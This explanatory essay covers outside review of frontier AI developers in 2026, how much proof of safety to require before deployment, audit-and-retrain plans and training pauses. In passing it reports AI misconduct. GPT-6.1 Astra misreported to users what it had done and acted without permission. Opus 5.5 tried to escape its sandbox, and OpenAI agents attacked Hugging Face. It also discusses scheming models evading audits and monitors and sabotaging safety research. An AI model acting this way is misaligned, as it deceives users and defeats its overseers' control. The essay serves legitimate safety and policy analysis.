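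Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. The comparison fits the day-to-day work, since inspectors who are always present can follow a problem as it develops. But bank inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that and says the three violated its policies on sensitive company information. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement from these statements, but the dismissals could still affect reviews, because staff who fear losing their jobs may tell evaluators less. METR has proposed that developers allow private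 interviews with staff, which would help if employees trust that the interviews are private.

### Who pays, and what counts as passing

Financial auditors also take money from the companies they audit, but they usually have to follow legal rules about independence and an agreed accounting standard. AI evaluators have fewer such rules and less agreement on standards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, so a harsh review could put Accenture's other income at risk. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

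METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It also takes free access and computing credits from developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Relying on donations removes the simplest conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access, and that dependence shaped the *Frontier Risk Report*. Funding reviews through a levy on developers and having a regulator choose the reviewer would address both problems, but would require a law.

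It is also unclear what an auditor should check against. METR graded Anthropic's report with its own scale, while Stelling and colleagues used their own criteria. Ratings such as "very low" lack a strict definition. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. An audit could still verify specific facts, such as whether a classifier ran on every route to the model.

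### Secrecy and speed

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows how redaction can affect a review. METR worked with internal data and interviewed employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but was very uncertain about that figure.

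According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR's researchers were also uncertain how to interpret the data, so readers cannot defer to a settled expert view.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the material was dangerous to publish.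 A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without anyone publishing the data.

Reviews also take time. METR's May review appeared nine weeks after it began, and did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described in a risk update the month before. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, more than three months after that date. In the meantime Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

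If models improve twice as fast, a review that takes just as long goes out of date twice as quickly. Embedded evaluators could work with less delay because they don't have to negotiate access for each new model. They could also examine a model before the company starts using it internally, which reviewers of a finished report cannot do.

### What partial review has changed

The case for incomplete review is that a reviewer can correct some claims without being able to verify all of them. METR learned of the unanswered survey question because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim about "none of the participants" and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Anthropic also revised its 2025 sabotage report several times because of METR's review. These corrections concern how the company described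 its evidence. METR accepted the overall rating in all three reviews, and none of the reviews reports that Anthropic delayed a release because of the criticism.

Reviewers can also find faults in the safeguards. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI and also made several discoveries. A developer can fix such faults even if the reviewer hasn't seen everything else.

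Access to unreleased models affected METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold speed-up in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. With data on newer internal models, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up on the same kind of benchmark index. METR's 95 percent range is 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference is well within the uncertainty, but the internal models made the acceleration easier to see.

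Outsiders can also compare the study's findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish responded to the study by promising a report on where the company stands against the policy. Anthropic might reach a different conclusion from Cotra's, but it will have to explain why in public.

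## How much proof to require before deployment

People who agree about what a model's tests found may still disagree about releasing it, because they disagree about who has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any chance of a severe accident from 0.01 to 5 percent, and everyone agrees that society should accept at most 1 percent. If the developer has to show that the risk is below 1 percent, it cannot, and the model is not released. But the developer releases the model if a regulator has to show that the risk is above 1 percent, because the evidence does not establish that either. Estimates of AI risk often have ranges this wide, so the burden of proof can determine whether a model is released.

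Companies rarely state which burden of proof they accept. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised a new safety post by the company because he thought it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is more cautious than that, since it recommends acting "before risks fully materialize". But under its approach, these efforts start as harmful effects begin to surface, so someone still has to notice a sign of trouble first.

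### Showing that the risk is low

The strictest rule would make the developer show that absolute risk is low, as operators of nuclear plants and airliners must. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's policy on severe risks, called for something close to this when he left the company in October 2026. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as writing that frontier labs should "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with enough redundancy that an ordinary human error cannot lead to disaster. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described the ideal safety case as a checkable argument for an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, though they thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible.

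One objection to a high standard of proof is that if nobody can meet it, it amounts to a ban. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. Long (2026) explains part of the difficulty in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Safety engineers start by defining the system's boundary and the conditions it will operate in, and they usually consider only its intended use. Long thinks it is unclear how to do this for a highly capable AI system, or whether the method would work.

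Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, wants governments to attempt an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. But he doubts that requiring safety cases would amount to a ban. Nobody knows, even in theory, what a compelling case for a dangerous model would look like, so auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, and companies would then carry on as they do now "with a stamp of approval".

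Westover also worries that a safety-case rule could hold American companies back for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. The two worries are opposites, but both are reasonable because nobody can predict how auditors would apply the standard. As a stopgap, he prefers rules that need little judgement, such as forbidding companies to use any model less than six months old for AI research. A regulator could enforce that rule without assessing safety cases, but the rule would delay safe models as long as dangerous ones.

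A developer can also require more proof as its models become more capable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires systems with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. Systems with "Critical" capability also need such safeguards during development. This approach avoids holding a harmless chatbot to the standard of proof used for nuclear plants, but it leaves open how low the risk must be.

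### Counting only the risk a company adds

A company can instead argue that marginal risk is what counts. If its rivals will release similar models anyway, it loses money and influence by holding back and may not make the world any safer. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless.

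Anthropic applied a version of this reasoning in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

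Every developer can excuse its own release by pointing to the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies have similar models and an attacker needs only one of them. The chance of a catastrophe is 4.2 percent if one company releases its model, and each further release adds 0.2 points, so the chance is 5 percent if all five do. Each company can then truthfully say that withholding its own model would lower the risk only from 5 to 4.8 percent. These five reductions add up to one percentage point, but the risk would fall by five points if all the companies held back.

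The example also shows why Anthropic's condition about having a lead is sensible. If only one company has such a model, it is responsible for the whole 4.2 percent, so pausing achieves a great deal until another company catches up. But the company has to judge its own lead, and it has a commercial interest in finding that the lead is small. After Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he thought the company had a clear lead. He suggested that it release no new Opus or Mythos models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up.

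If a rule bound every company, none could use its competitors as an excuse, and developers have started to ask for such a rule. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Governments could still make the same excuse about other countries. Westover replies that the United States is several months ahead of China, and that much Chinese progress comes from following American work. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, although by how much is uncertain.

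### Correcting mistakes along the way

Another approach gives up on strong proof in advance and concentrates on catching errors. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Sam Bowman, compares it to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The plan is for early systems with roughly the abilities of human experts, and it works as follows:

1. Train the model with the usual methods.
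2. Audit it several times during training, using many different techniques at once.
3. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, look for the approximate cause.
4. Go back to an earlier stage of training, change what seems to have gone wrong, and try again.
5. Once nothing more turns up, release the model gradually and keep watching it. If new warning signs appear, return to step 3.

Bowman thinks that about half a dozen audits, each done well, would be enough, because a model of this kind could hardly evade all of them at once. He does not claim that any single audit is reliable, and he admits that the plan largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". He defends it as the quicker way to reach most levels of confidence that a developer could realistically achieve soon.

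A developer who keeps retraining until the audits find nothing may end up selecting a misaligned model that evades them. This risk is greater when training rarely produces an aligned model. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 percent of training attempts produce an aligned model, 38 percent produce a misaligned one that the audits catch, and 2 percent produce a misaligned one that they miss. Two of every 62 models that pass are then misaligned, or about 3 percent. Now suppose that training is harder than the developer thinks, so only 10 percent of attempts produce an aligned model, while the audits catch 88 percent and still miss 2 percent. Two of every 12 models that pass are then misaligned, or about 17 percent, even though the audits catch a larger share of the misaligned models.

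The developer doesn't know which of these situations it is in, but repeated failures suggest the harder one. Four failures in a row would happen about 2 percent of the time in the easier case and 60 percent of the time in the harder one. A model that passes on the fifth attempt therefore deserves less trust than one that passes on the first, even if their audit reports are identical. The calculation assumes each attempt is independent. If the developer only trains away the symptom the last audit found, the share that slips through will also rise. Bowman thinks thousands of rounds might do little harm if the audits are excellent and varied, but a handful could be too many if there are only two or three audits.

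Correction also works only if people notice a failure and can undo it. In July 2026 OpenAI described a case that went fairly well. It had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after the model did things that earlier tests had not predicted. It turned those failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in real use. Robinson objects that the next failure may be much worse. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as writing that releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures". Bowman's plan carries less of this risk than ordinary trial and error because most of the audits come before release, but he too expects it to stop working once models reason much better than people do.

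### Waiting for evidence of harm

Many people think that governments should restrict AI only on solid evidence of harm, since early rules may block useful products to prevent imaginary dangers. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that this standard gives companies a reason not to look for harm. AI companies do much of the safety research themselves and have become more secretive about the results. The tobacco industry spent decades paying for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

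Hiscott's evidence that something similar is happening in AI is weaker. She cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88 percent of AI academics had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. The study shows that such ties are common, but not that they changed anyone's findings. Hiscott also notes that some AI companies advertise the risks of their own technology, though she suspects this may help them influence the rules. The argument about incentives holds even if no company has acted on them, because any rule triggered by evidence gives companies a reason to avoid finding it.

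The same incentive exists under strict rules. Westover points out that if a company must stop when a model looks dangerous, it has a reason to avoid tests in which the model might misbehave, such as cybersecurity exercises. The remedy in both cases is to require companies to look for danger. Hiscott recommends that developers register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor effects after release. She calls these process rules, which govern how a company works, like nutrition labelling in the food industry. She distinguishes them from substantive rules, which limit what a company may sell, like a ban on an ingredient. Process rules are a good starting point for people who want more evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much danger would justify a substantive rule.

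A related view is that regulators should look at where and how people use AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that safety is not a property of a model alone. On this view, defences around a model matter more than proof about the model itself. For example, a model that writes a polite email about an unpaid invoice has no way to distinguish a business from a fraudster, but an email provider that sees 10,000 copies go out can make a good guess.

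This argument is persuasive for fraud, where banks and email providers already have such defences, but less so for harms that nobody downstream can stop in time. It also doesn't necessarily favour developers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment, so a regulator who looked at the setting of use would have had to look inside the developer.

### Why strong safety cases may not arrive in time

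Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who criticised the format of safety cases, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce strong ones if AI that outperforms top human experts is built within four years. By a strong case he means one showing that a company's chance of ever causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is below about 0.25 percent. He put the chance that companies would make such cases for the first of these systems at less than 20 percent.

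One reason is that a safety case would have to show that the model's weights are secure against theft by the most capable states, even in their most determined operations. He thinks no company could reach that level of security in time without severely hampering its own work.

The other main reason is scheming, which Greenblatt thinks nobody will be able to rule out. Even if all the evidence turned out well, which he considers about 15 percent likely, he would put the chance that the model is a schemer at around 3 percent. Monitoring and other controls would then have to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach the 0.25 percent limit. He thinks there is perhaps a 40 percent chance that even a tenfold cut is infeasible at a price a competitive company could pay. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of getting both good evidence and a feasible tenfold cut is only about 9 percent (0.15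 × 0.6). Even then, the remaining risk, not counting theft, would be 0.3 percent, slightly above the limit.

These are one person's estimates, and the calculation is pessimistic in counting every scheming model that escapes control as a catastrophe. If only one in ten of those models caused a catastrophe, the 3 percent would fall to 0.3 percent even without any controls. But a developer who used that figure in a safety case would have to justify it, and there is no record of scheming models to use as evidence.

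AI might also do much of the missing research. Greenblatt imagines one year in which AI makes researchers three times as fast and another in which it makes them ten times as fast. Together these would add 11 years of work, which he halves to about six to account for delays and other losses. But roughly five of those six years come from the systems that make researchers ten times as fast, and someone would first have to show that those systems were not sabotaging the safety research.

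He does not expect companies to stop when they lack a strong case. A pause of many years would ruin a company's competitive position, and he thinks most would continue even if they believed they were causing a 5 percent existential risk each year. Although he rates the absolute risk as high, he also makes the marginal argument that a relatively responsible company often should continue, because it can use its systems to reduce the danger from less careful companies.

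Greenblatt would be wrong if the powerful systems arrived much later, or if researchers learned to understand a model's internal workings well enough to rule out scheming. He could also be wrong if governments forced all the leading companies to wait, so that waiting didn't ruin any of them. A looser limit of 5 percent would be easier to meet, though he thinks it would still require security strong enough to keep out a state. He considered each of these and thought none likely within four years, but the politics had changed considerably by the autumn of 2026.

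### Two decisions in September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, OpenAI says, this documentation should amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

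The proposal moves the burden of proof earlier, since most AI safety cases have been about release. That is sensible after a summer in which models caused harm during testing. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines, under which developers should limit how often a model may recognise tests before training has to stop, keep records that nobody can alter, and attack their own isolation systems with models from the training run. The guidelines do not cover use inside the company or release to the public.

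Mowshowitz says the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve a run, and he would add the board and members of the technical staff. He would also count an attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He thinks carrying out the whole list would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That seems right, because most of the items show that the company took precautions, and a safety case also has to show how much risk is left.

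The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. As Mowshowitz quotes the report, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

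The decision required much less evidence than a safety case would. OpenAI only had to compare two models on the same tests and see that the newer one behaved worse. It did not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, or even show that GPT-6 Astra was safe. A bad result is also more reliable than a good one, because a model that hides its faults from tests would be unlikely to show more of them. So tests too weak to prove a model safe can still provide enough evidence to stop a release.

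OpenAI also gave up relatively little by stopping. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which is the loop in Bowman's plan, so it would be useful for OpenAI to report how many attempts it makes before a version passes. The case is weak evidence of what a company would do if its most valuable model failed in the same way and a rival was about to overtake it.

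### What it took to restart training

Developers also paused training several times in 2026.

| Start | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned frontier run | Still on hold on 19 August |
| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Until 1 October |
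| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model | At least six weeks |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research and that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

It is harder to tell what evidence OpenAI required before it restarted training. In August it said it would put its largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, but it gave no figure for how much would be enough. Before the October restart, it cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Engadget's *OpenAI says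 it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would be. Cutting off access was a good choice because OpenAI couldn't prove its models were trustworthy, and the restriction made the training run depend less on that proof.

By November, both companies had made their requirements more formal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused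 the delay. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on its successor's capabilities.

Amodei wants the law to make that waiting period 60 to 90 days and let regulators block the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities. This goes well beyond the marginal reasoning in Anthropic's February policy, but the two are compatible because a law would also hold back Anthropic's American rivals.

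Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal within hours. OpenAI wants companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some gains, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

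None of this refutes Greenblatt's forecast yet, because he expected companies to delay for short periods and the longest of these delays lasted only weeks. A law that let regulators stop everyone until the evidence was good enough would challenge his forecast much more seriously.

### What the disagreement depends on

A simple calculation shows where people disagree. Let p be the chance of a severe accident if the developer goes ahead now, q the chance if it waits and uses the time well, H the harm from an accident and C the cost of waiting. Delay is worthwhile if

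(p − q) × H > C

Suppose delaying deployment for six more weeks of work would cut the chance of an accident from 1 to 0.9 percent. If the accident would kill a million people, the delay saves 1,000 lives on average. If the worst outcome is many mistaken refunds that the company can reverse, the delay is probably a waste. People who want strong proof tend to expect irreversible harms, while those who favour correcting mistakes expect to have time to fix most failures. Both can be right about different dangers, which is a reason to require more proof before giving a model access to a biology laboratory than before letting it answer customers' questions.

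The size of p − q depends on whether warning signs appear before a model can do irreversible damage. Current models have produced plenty of them. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Asianet Newsable reports that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs. Bowman's plan relies on such signs continuing to appear in time. They are less likely to appear if models get better at hiding misbehaviour, and a developer that waits for one may then learn nothing.

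Delaying deployment can harm people too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does bring cures forward, people who would have been cured will die during each month of delay. Delay can also let a less careful developer take the lead, in which case q may be no lower than p. But a developer that cites either harm should estimate its size, because both are as uncertain as the risks, and citing them favours the developer's business.

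The hardest disagreement is whether strong assurance is possible at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for much more capable ones. If Amodei is right, a few years of delay might produce real proof. If he is wrong, a rule that requires proof is a permanent ban on the most capable systems, and anyone who rejects the ban has to accept a risk that nobody can measure well.
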